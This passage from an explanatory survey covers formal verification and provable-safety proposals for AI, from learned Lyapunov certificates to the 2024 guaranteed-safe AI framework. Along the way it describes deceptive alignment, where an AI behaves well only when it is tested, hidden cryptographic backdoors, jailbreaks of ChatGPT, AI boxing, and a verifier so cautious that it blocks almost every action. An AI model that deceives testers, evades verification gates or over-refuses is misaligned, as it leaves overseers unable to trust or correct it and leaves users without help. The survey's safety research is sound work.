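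The score $1.5^x$ doesn't meet the last condition, because its average stays level. The score $1.4^x$ does, because its average shrinks by about 1.1% a minute. Dividing it by its starting value gives $\lambda=1.4^8\approx14.8$. The resulting bound on overflow is weaker, about 0.068, but this score also proves that the tank will not run forever.

Engineers have long used similar certificates for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function, like the energy of a marble in a bowl, is positive everywhere except at the resting point and always decreases as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system will settle down. A barrier function is negative at the start and positive wherever the system is unsafe. The system's motion can never carry it from negative to positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

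### Learning the certificate

We could find the number 1.5 by algebra, but no general recipe exists for systems that move in more complicated ways. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as $V$. A program called the learner adjusts this network until the conditions hold at every state in a sample. A checker then searches all the states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and the learner adjusts the network again.

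For the tank, the learner might begin with $V(x)=2^x$, which would put the chance of overflow at no more than 0.4%. That bound is false, since the true chance is 2.2%. The checker would return a counterexample such as level 5, where the score is 32 but the average score a minute later is 35.2. The learner might then try $V(x)=x$, which passes because the level falls by 0.2 a minute on average. This proves that the chance of overflow is at most 2/10, or 20%, which is correct but too loose to be much use.

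Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, used this loop on a system with two variables:

$$\dot x=-x+xy,\qquad \dot y=-y$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, the squared distance from the resting point, $x^2+y^2$, fails because the term $xy$ can push $x$ outward. At $x=10$, $y=3$, the function increases at a rate of 382. A network with two hidden units that square their inputs can give $y$ more weight, as in $x^2+2500y^2$, which decreases everywhere within 100 units of the resting point except at that point itself. The loop used by Abate and colleagues found its own function for this region in the third round, after two counterexamples.

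They tested the method on four systems with two or three variables. In one comparison on the two-variable system, most runs using certificate networks with two hidden layers timed out once the region's radius reached 100. They also warn that the loop may never finish.

Much of the difficulty comes from checking the condition. One common method divides the state space into small cells and proves the condition in each. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. The proof also has to account for everything the controller might do within a cell, which again requires methods for analysing networks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), for example, uses interval bound propagation to check its certificates. One of its test problems is a pendulum that a neural network has to balance upright while random forces disturb it.

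Another way to handle a harder task is to divide it into stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained a separate controller and certificate for each stage of a route through nine simulated rooms. The risks add up across stages, so ten stages that each succeed with probability 0.99 guarantee only about 0.90 for the whole route. The team therefore also proved a tighter bound on the risk that each certificate allows.

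Learned certificates have worked especially well on computer hardware, where the designers have already written down exactly how the system behaves. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The team builds a monitor that looks for violations, such as a request that waits for ever, and trains a network to assign a number to each state. The number must never rise, and must drop by at least a fixed amount each time the monitor passes through certain states. A violation would pass through those states infinitely often, but the number can't drop for ever, so no violation is possible. Before checking the network with a solver, the team rounds its weights to a fixed precision so that the check is exact.

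On 194 standard hardware problems, with time limits of up to five hours, this method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than the academic tool ABC. The method uses the neural network only as the certificate, and the system it verifies is an ordinary circuit.

In 2026, certificates for physical systems still covered only a few variables. One set of problems in the competition consisted of twelve control problems with two to six variables, and the best tools settled all of them. Another set concerned a neural network flying a simulated quadcopter in two dimensions, with six variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 cases, 68 of them with proofs, and no other tool proved any. To make the quadcopter easier to analyse, the benchmark's designers had replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so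 the proofs apply to this approximation and not to a real quadcopter.

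## Provable-safety proposals from within AI safety (2020–2023)

While verification researchers were proving facts about small networks, several people who expected far more capable AI began to propose much larger uses of proof. They had few working tools, but they described what someone would have to prove about a very capable system, and most expected AI to find the proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later counted these proposals, together with Seshia's and Wing's work, as central examples of a single approach.

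### Translating mathematics by machine

A proof assistant can only check statements written in its own formal language, and people translate ordinary mathematics into that language very slowly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took over 20 person-years. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) argued that an AI could learn to do this translation, which he called autoformalization.

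A system that translates each sentence directly into a formal statement has no good way to tell a wrong translation from a theorem it can't yet prove. In a 2019 draft, Szegedy proposed using two networks instead. One turns a picture of a textbook page into a list of numbers that roughly identifies the right formal statement. The other derives new theorems from ones the system has already proved, looking for one whose numbers are close to those from the page. Each match becomes training data. The system would then never learn from a false statement, though it could still learn from a true one that means something different from the text.

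Szegedy expected the same system to take a request in plain English and produce a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof assistant would check the proof, but it can't check whether the specification matches the request. If someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the AI formalises this as "the output is in increasing order", a program that always returns an empty list passes.

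Szegedy presented this as a route to general AI, and predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade. He wasn't proposing a safety plan, although the abstract of a later talk, *AI for automating mathematics*, mentions the safety of AI systems. His idea mattered for safety because proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years, and the effort required would be a much smaller obstacle if machines did the work.

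### Russell's off switch

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, meant something quite different by "provably beneficial" AI. Verification starts from a written requirement, but Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't necessarily put their values into words, so a machine should remain uncertain about its objective and learn it from human behaviour.

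Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let its owner decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is $0.8\times10=8$. In general, for a plan of uncertain value $U$,

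$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so the robot never loses by leaving its off switch alone.

This depends on the owner deciding well. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8-12e$, which drops below 4 once $e$ exceeds one third. A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 99% sure the plan is good, acting immediately is better if the owner errs just over 2% of the time or more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point in general terms, and adds that a robot with too much uncertainty would keep asking and be of little use.

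This theorem, proved by hand, is about an idealised robot that calculates expected values correctly. It doesn't establish whether a trained network behaves like that robot. In the slides for one talk, Russell put an asterisk after both "provably" and "beneficial".

### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", wanted a proof about an AI that acts on the whole world. In December 2022 he posted a draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The AI's task would be to end the period in which someone else might build a catastrophic AI, without causing a catastrophe itself. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* argues against merging planning, decisions, action and auditing into "a single opaque process".

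Dalrymple's plan keeps these jobs separate. AI services draft a mathematical model of the world from scientific data, and people review it piece by piece, much as programmers review code. Other AI services help people state, in the model's language, which outcomes they can't accept. Developers then train a policy, which chooses the actions, and a model checker bounds the chance that the policy leads to one of those outcomes. AI may guide the checker's search, which can change its speed but not its answer, because the checker itself is verified.

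The model would contain ranges of probabilities as well as single values. In the water-tank example, the level rose each minute with probability 0.4. If the engineers know only that this probability lies between 0.35 and 0.45, the chance of overflow lies between 0.5% and 7.7%, and a guarantee has to use the higher figure. Dalrymple hoped that such ranges would be wide enough to include whatever a deceptive policy was planning, yet narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The traffic model in which any driver may swerve at any moment is too wide for any useful policy to pass. A commenter who summarised the plan pointed out that a lot depends on this balance, and that someone should be able to demonstrate it first in a toy example.

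Dalrymple looked for a property that rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He didn't try to specify everything people value. He had once shared the common criticism of Russell that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but had come to think good enough models were plausible.

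He also believed that if any of his main assumptions were false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is doubtful for the world model, because the proof may still succeed if the model leaves out something dangerous, as a simulator without shadows would have done for the taxiing plane. By March 2024 Dalrymple called the draft largely outdated because his ARIA programme had replaced it.

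### Designs that arrive with their own proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, argued that aligning AI with human preferences can't be enough when anyone can download a model and alter it. They said people should therefore expect hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and build machines that it can't subvert.

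The basic component of these proposals is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Suppose an operator asks an untrusted AI for a program to fly a drone, and requires that the drone stay inside a certain area. The AI returns the program with a proof that it meets the requirement. The drone's hardware checks the proof step by step and won't run the program if any step fails. The AI's motives don't matter, because even a malicious AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. The checker can also be as small as 300 lines of Python, as one for the proof language Metamath is, and that checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

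People would need to understand the checker and the requirement, but not the program or its proof. The requirement is still a weak point. The HACMS red team bypassed a geofence on one aircraft because the specification was weak, a flaw no proof checker would have detected.

Large systems would consist of parts, each with its own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this to also make proofs much easier to find, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a trillion candidates of 40 symbols, but only about two million if the prover can split the task into two proofs of 20. The prover still has to find a good place to split.

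Tegmark and Omohundro thought the finished programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings looked too messy to verify. They proposed that networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then extract into ordinary code using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. They saw no reason for the resulting code to perform worse. This was a guess, because nobody in 2023 could turn a large language model into readable code that did the same job.

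The checker needs hardware that nobody can bypass. Tegmark and Omohundro call hardware "provably compliant" if it provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key and an AI chip that runs only proof-carrying code. Before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesiser starts, secure hardware inside it would check that the action meets a formal rule, which they call a provable contract.

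An attacker might open the case, so the device would also carry sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric fields. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys and could no longer authorise anything. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could also set off the sensors on purpose to disable equipment, so the wider network would have to survive losing some of its devices. They wanted proofs that the sensors would detect "every physically possible attack". This goes far beyond seL4, whose proofs assume that the hardware works.

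They apply this to a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and releases it from drones. The AI, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety, so the attack would fail if any one of them did not operate. Whether anyone could prove a DNA sequence safe is itself a hard question. Some of their other controls need no definition of harm. A program could carry an expiry date, after which compliant hardware would no longer run it. A chip could stop working outside a permitted region, or it could need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could cut off.

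The subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", and the argument for "only" rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Gödel proved that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, since one could in principle check every state.

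But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and it may be safe even though nobody could write the proof down. To avoid this problem, Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people can verify them, as the seL4 team did. The argument also covers only attacks that the description of the machine allows for.

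### Safe infrastructure or a safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro had two aims, which later debate often confused. One was to make infrastructure safe against AI. Here the proof is about a lock, a chip or an operating system, and the AI is modelled only as an attacker that may try anything within stated limits, so nobody has to understand the AI or even know that there is one. The seL4 proof already treats the programs above the kernel this way, and in HACMS attackers with full control of one partition failed to get into the rest of the aircraft.

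The other aim is to make an AI's own conduct safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Proving that an AI never lies requires a mathematical definition of lying and probably a model of the people it talks to. Verification researchers had achieved nothing close to this by 2023.

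In a 2024 forum debate, someone asked Omohundro whether he meant one could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He replied, "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He wanted software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and cryptography that withstands mathematical attack. This goal is narrower and more credible than the one in the 2023 paper. But an AI might still build up resources outside the protected infrastructure, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge".

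Part of the confusion probably comes from the proof checker, which can serve either aim. An untrusted AI can submit a design for a lock or a plan for its own next action, and the checker works the same way for both. The hard part is the specification, which is fairly short for the lock but may be impossible to write for the plan.

### Bengio's cautious scientist

In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed in *AI Scientists* to build an AI that only develops theories to explain data and has no goals of its own. Such an AI could also screen the actions of other AIs by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause major harm and rejecting the action if that probability is above a tiny threshold.

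The AI has to consider many theories because several may fit the same data. Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, gives the example of a robot that faces two doors and has two theories that fit everything it has seen. In one theory, the left-hand door kills people and the right-hand door leads to cake. In the other, the left-hand door leads to cake and the right-hand door leads to nothing. If the robot picks one theory at random, it has a one-in-two chance of picking the theory that favours the left-hand door, and that theory has a one-in-two chance of being wrong, so the robot kills people a quarter of the time. A robot that considers both theories chooses the right-hand door, because neither theory predicts that it kills anyone.

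With more theories, the AI weighs each theory $H$ by Bayes' rule, given data $D$:

$$P(H\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid H)\,P(H)$$

The starting probability $P(H)$ could be proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the theory in bits. A theory ten bits longer than its rival then starts out about a thousand times less likely. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests searching for a single theory that would rule an action out. In context $c$, the AI rejects action $a$ if it finds any $H$ for which

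$$P(H,\ \text{harm}\mid a,c,D) > \text{threshold}$$

Suppose the threshold is 1%. A theory with a probability of 2% that predicts harm with certainty is enough to block the action. But if ten theories, each with a probability of 0.5%, all predict harm with certainty, none crosses the threshold, although the total risk is 5%. The search therefore protects people only if the true theory is probable enough. Bengio's 2023 rule, which adds the risk over all theories, would have blocked the action in the second case.

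Nobody can list all the theories, so Bengio would train a large neural network to propose them and estimate their probabilities. He expects the estimates to approach the exact values as computing power increases, so that more computation makes the AI safer. The estimates from any actual trained network may still differ considerably from the exact values.

Bengio worries most that the network will miss a plausible theory. Drawing more theories from the same network won't reveal the missing one, because the network almost never produces it. He proposes searching more widely and including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the AI would overlook only what people had also overlooked. He thinks it would be better still to have a neural network prove that no dangerous theory exists above the threshold, the approach he attributes to Dalrymple.

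Bengio, now scientific director of LawZero, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that training an AI to be honest would make it safe. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of the interview, he has since extended the design to AI that acts in the world and believes the guarantees still hold. Critics quoted in the summary doubt that the method would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

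## The guaranteed-safe AI framework (2024)

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their plans were. In May 2024 they published a joint position paper with 13 others, including Seshia, Wing, Szegedy and Omohundro. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, a researcher at Oxford, led the drafting. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the combination of world model, safety specification and verifier back to a problem-solving program from 1961, and argue that several research programmes had converged on it. They also argue that, unlike testing, it can provide a trustworthy upper limit on the chance that an AI system causes harm.

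### Why testing alone falls short

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had evaluated it for months. An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find.

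Testing can still produce estimates of failure rates, though. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without failing, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. For 95% confidence, testers need about three million failure-free miles. A more serious problem is that the estimate applies only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start driving more aggressively around the car as they get used to it.

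Tests of advanced AI are even less likely to resemble later use. A system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. A powerful system would also change the world it operates in, and so face situations that no tester could have tried.

Better engineering can strengthen the numbers. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, both will miss only one in a million, provided that their failures are independent (in fog they may not be). But Dalrymple and colleagues expect that systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophe will need an explicit model of the world. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. However, an AI system, unlike a bridge,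 might work against its engineers.

This argument shows that test results depend on an assumption about the future, but not that anyone can avoid making such an assumption. A proof about a model depends on assumptions too. Nora Ammann, who coordinated the paper with Ben Goldhaber, makes a more modest case in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She says a world model makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can criticise them.

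### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They set three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
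3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

An appendix puts this into mathematics. A policy $\pi$ looks at everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The other three parts are functions:

$$m: S\times A\to\mathcal P(\Delta(O\times S)),\qquad \psi:\Pi\times M\to[0,1],\qquad V_\psi:\Pi\times M\to\mathcal P([0,1])$$

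The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the next state. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the verifier's output lies in a permissible set.

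In the water-tank example, $\pi$ is the network that operates the valve. Suppose $m$ allows the level to rise each minute with any probability from 0.35 to 0.45, and $\psi$ is the highest chance of overflow this permits, which is 7.7%. A verifier that uses the score $(11/9)^x$ can prove only that the chance is at most 20%, so it returns the range from 0 to 0.20. The system passes if the town accepts a risk of 25%, but fails if the town accepts only 10%, even though the true risk is below that limit. To pass at 10%, the system would need a verifier that can prove a bound of 10% or less.

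The appendix also allows a verifier that never stops and keeps improving its estimate. (The condition it gives for this makes the range grow over time instead of shrink, which must be a slip.)

The formal version leaves out the first and third criteria. A model in which the tank's level never rises would satisfy the formal version, and the verifier would correctly report a zero chance of overflow. The safety guarantee therefore depends mostly on the third criterion, which is stated only in words, and no proof inside a model can show that the model has left nothing out. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if the world were too complex to model, every other approach to safety would fail too.

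### What each field contributed

The AI system's policy, the world model and the safety specification closely match the system, environment and property in Seshia's account of verified AI. Over-approximation, run-time monitors, simple backup controllers and the advice to specify a whole car instead of its camera also came from the verification of cars and aircraft. Seshia's environment model mainly had to describe what the surroundings might do to a car, but the world model must also describe what the AI system might do to its surroundings, possibly much later.

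AI safety researchers contributed the assumption that the AI system itself may be the adversary. The framework makes no assumptions about how developers build the system and treats its outputs only as proposals. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann compares this with "AI boxing", the older idea of limiting a system's contact with the world, for example by only letting it answer questions. Boxing offers little protection if the answers can manipulate people. The framework instead uses a "verification gate", which lets a proposal take effect only if the verifier finds its risk low enough.

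The form of the specification also draws on ideas from AI safety. Researchers often give an AI system a reward to maximise, and if the reward has no upper limit, the system can always gain by optimising further. This is dangerous if the reward is slightly wrong, because hard optimisation magnifies the error, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a specification that a system can satisfy completely. For instance, once the chance of overflow is below 10%, the system gains nothing by reducing it further.

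They also warn that they don't use "safety" in the strict sense of formal methods, but for the most important requirements of any kind.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies these levels to an AI system that controls a dam.

| Level | World model | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
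| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past operation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts water levels |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they made themselves | A generator that gives enough weight to hydrologists' published models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for rain, inflow and gates that hydrologists have checked |
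| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A river model that someone has proved consistent with the physics of water |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never orders both gates open at once" |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model. At level 5, the requirement concerns only the controller's own output, so a proof that the controller meets it holds whatever the river does but doesn't establish that the valley stays dry.

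A simulator with excellent predictions ranks only at level 1, partly because nobody can inspect its assumptions, and learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose the simulator judges 999 of every 1,000 gate plans correctly and wrongly approves the other one. A planner that searches for the approved plan with the most electricity may well choose the wrongly approved one, because ignoring flood limits produces more power. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

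The simulated quadcopter in the 2026 verification competition had a level 1 model because a small trained network replaced its equations of motion.

Learned models might do better if people could analyse them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic model as they learn, and points to methods that measure how far such a model differs from what it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write the world model as a program, which experts can read. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) develops this idea for domains that people can specify exactly. Once a verified program defines what each action does, the remaining errors are in the specification and in perception, where someone has to match the program's symbols to real things.

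Dalrymple and colleagues expect a world model to be easier to understand than the AI system's policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than the play of a strong chess program. The argument is reasonable for chess, where people wrote the rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a river and the towns along it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places hand-built models, such as those engineers use for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high. The formula for a braking car is hand-built, but it belongs at level 3 unless someone proves that the real road and tyres can't do worse than the value of $b$ it assumes.

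### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that never rules out anything the real system can do. Let $f$ describe how the real system changes in one step and $g$ how the model changes, and let $a$ link each real state to its simplified descriptions. If a semicolon means "and then", the condition is

$$f\,;a\ \preceq\ a\,;g$$

Suppose the real system takes a step and someone describes the resulting state. The model, starting from a description of the original state, must allow that result, and may allow others. This is close to the refinement relation between seL4's C code and its abstract specification.

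The heater from the first section is a small example. Suppose its thermometer rounds to the nearest degree, so a reading of 20 covers temperatures from 19.5 up to 20.5. If the room loses between one and two degrees a minute with the heater off, a minute later it is between 17.5 and 19.5, and the next reading is 18 or 19. The model allowed both results, so it is sound in this case. If a draughty room can lose 2.2 degrees in that minute, its temperature can fall to 17.3, which gives a reading of 17. The model doesn't allow that reading, so the proof no longer applies to the room.

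Even when the model is sound, the proof concerns readings. "Never below 18" on the thermometer means never below 17.5 in the room.

At level 4, someone would have to prove this relation between a model and the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think existing physics is accurate enough, since gaps such as quantum gravity don't affect today's AI systems, but they expect the computation to be immense. They propose to build the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, and says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

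### People as a set of possibilities

Physics is little help in predicting what a pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose modelling people nondeterministically instead, so that the verifier has to check everything a person might do.

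This can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from a car's lane and may walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could reach the lane in 0.75 seconds, so a simple way to guarantee safety is to drive slowly enough to stop within that time. If the brakes need half a second to take hold, that leaves a quarter of a second of braking. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car can travel at no more than 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres an hour.

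If the modeller assumes that pedestrians never exceed 1 metre per second, the limit rises to 29 kilometres per hour. The car is now fast enough to be useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs. With a nondeterministic model, the modeller doesn't have to predict which action a person will take, but someone still has to decide which actions are possible.

### How errors in the model add up

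No realistic model will be right all the time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose someone has proved that a policy meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. The probability that it stays right throughout is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

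and so is the probability that the policy meets the specification in the real world. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is about 0.37, and for $\varepsilon=0.000001$ it is about 0.999. These are lower limits, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm.

If each step lasts one second, 1,000 steps take under 17 minutes. If the figure must stay above 99%, the first model can support a guarantee for only 10 seconds, and the second for nearly three hours. A year-long guarantee would need an $\varepsilon$ of about three in ten billion. This helps explain why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

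Verification researchers already had a result of this kind. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves that if two probabilistic models match to within $\varepsilon$ at each step, the probability of any event within $k$ steps differs between them by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and that no smaller bound works in general. Alessandro Abate is also one of the 2024 paper's 17 authors. Bian and Abate tried the bound on a made-up weather model, which they simplified by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands. The simplified model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer was 0.365845.

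Bian and Abate could calculate $\varepsilon$ because they had the exact model. For the real world, it has to be estimated. One way is to count how often the model's predictions fail, but this is a form of testing and has the limits described above. To be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million, the modeller needs about three million steps without an error, and must assume that later steps will be like them. By the same arithmetic, an error-free record supports a 99% guarantee only for a period about one three-hundredth as long as the record.

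A well-tested physical theory gives other grounds for trusting a model. Without such a theory, the framework brings back much of the uncertainty it was meant to remove.

### Eight levels of specification

At level 0 a system has no safety specification, and at level 1 a pool of people judge its behaviour. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, such as "don't help anyone build a weapon". Level 7, the highest, would encode everything people might want in every situation.

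Most of the useful possibilities lie between these. Level 3 covers limited properties that people can write by hand, such as a rule that a robot arm never leaves a marked area. At level 4 the rule is still in logic, but neural networks define some of its terms. For example, a network might decide what counts as a pedestrian in the rule "The car stays 2.5 metres from every pedestrian". At level 5 AI systems write the parts of a specification and people audit all of them. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification that people write themselves, with considerable effort.

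For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues use a "rulebook". The idea comes from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who developed it for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook puts its rules in order of priority and measures how badly the car violates each one. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying on the right side of a double line, the car may cross the line to avoid a person. If both rules were absolute, the car would have no permitted action in that situation.

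Such rules don't define harm in general. An appendix to the 2024 paper proposes a definition based on cause and effect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient's outcome scores 0.6 after one drug and would have scored 0.9 after another. The first drug caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. Whoever builds the model chooses the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition to a complex world is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

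### Where a real guarantee begins

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised tests to programs that examine a system's internals to find inputs that make it fail. The 4,000 simulated runs of Boeing's taxiing plane would fit around level 3, which uses randomly filled templates.

Level 6 methods would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and level 7 methods also start with the most suspicious inputs. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a limited time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. Level 10 requires an argument short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10.

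An electronic lock with a six-digit code shows why. The lock might have a fault that lets one wrong code open it. A tester who keeps entering random codes will eventually find the fault, but that gives the owner no assurance today. At level 8, the tester can use a formula to calculate that three million random attempts leave about 5% of the codes untried, so they would miss a single faulty code with a probability of about 5%. At level 9, the tester would have a proof that the lock's program accepts only the right code, and a small proof checker could confirm the proof even if no person could follow it. Reluplex's proofs and the certificate for the water tank are also at level 9, though for much smaller systems than the framework is meant for.

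The definition is looser than this scale. It accepts "asymptotic" guarantees, which become exact only with unlimited computation, so a system could apparently qualify with a verifier at level 6 or 7. That is probably a weaker guarantee than most people would expect from the term "guaranteed safe".

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which world model is true. Like Bengio's cautious scientist, their verifier weighs many models against the data. It keeps those that are still plausible and judges each action by whichever of them predicts the most harm. The bound holds only if the true model is among those it keeps.

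They tested this on a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features increase its reward. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the player has to balance reward against safety. The game has 1,024 possible patterns and lasts at most 25 turns.

A number $\alpha$ sets how plausible a theory must be for the verifier to keep it. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the verifier rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was near 0, the verifier blocked almost every action. At values in between, the verifier did about as well as a simple method that averages over all the theories and offers no guarantee of this kind.

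For 95% confidence in the bound with 1,024 equally likely patterns, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. That is close to the end of the range where the player can hardly act. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and say it is still unclear whether anyone can carry out the guaranteed-safe programme. Any real verifier would have to consider far more theories than the 1,024 in this toy game.

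### Translating C into Rust

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of problems the framework might solve. For each, they list a specification, a world model and an AI system, but no verifier. Of these, other researchers have since made the most progress on code translation.

Much of the world's software is written in C, where a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. Rust's compiler prevents most such mistakes, but rewriting old programs by hand is slow. A language model can translate them quickly, though it may change what they do. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues could point to solutions only for simple cases. One example is *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia and Qiu, 2024), in which language models translated code into specialised languages and wrote proofs that the two versions were equivalent.

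Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, tackled general C programs. One of their examples is a function that copies a list of numbers, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours, to find out whether the list contains a duplicate. All the parts of the framework are easy to identify here:

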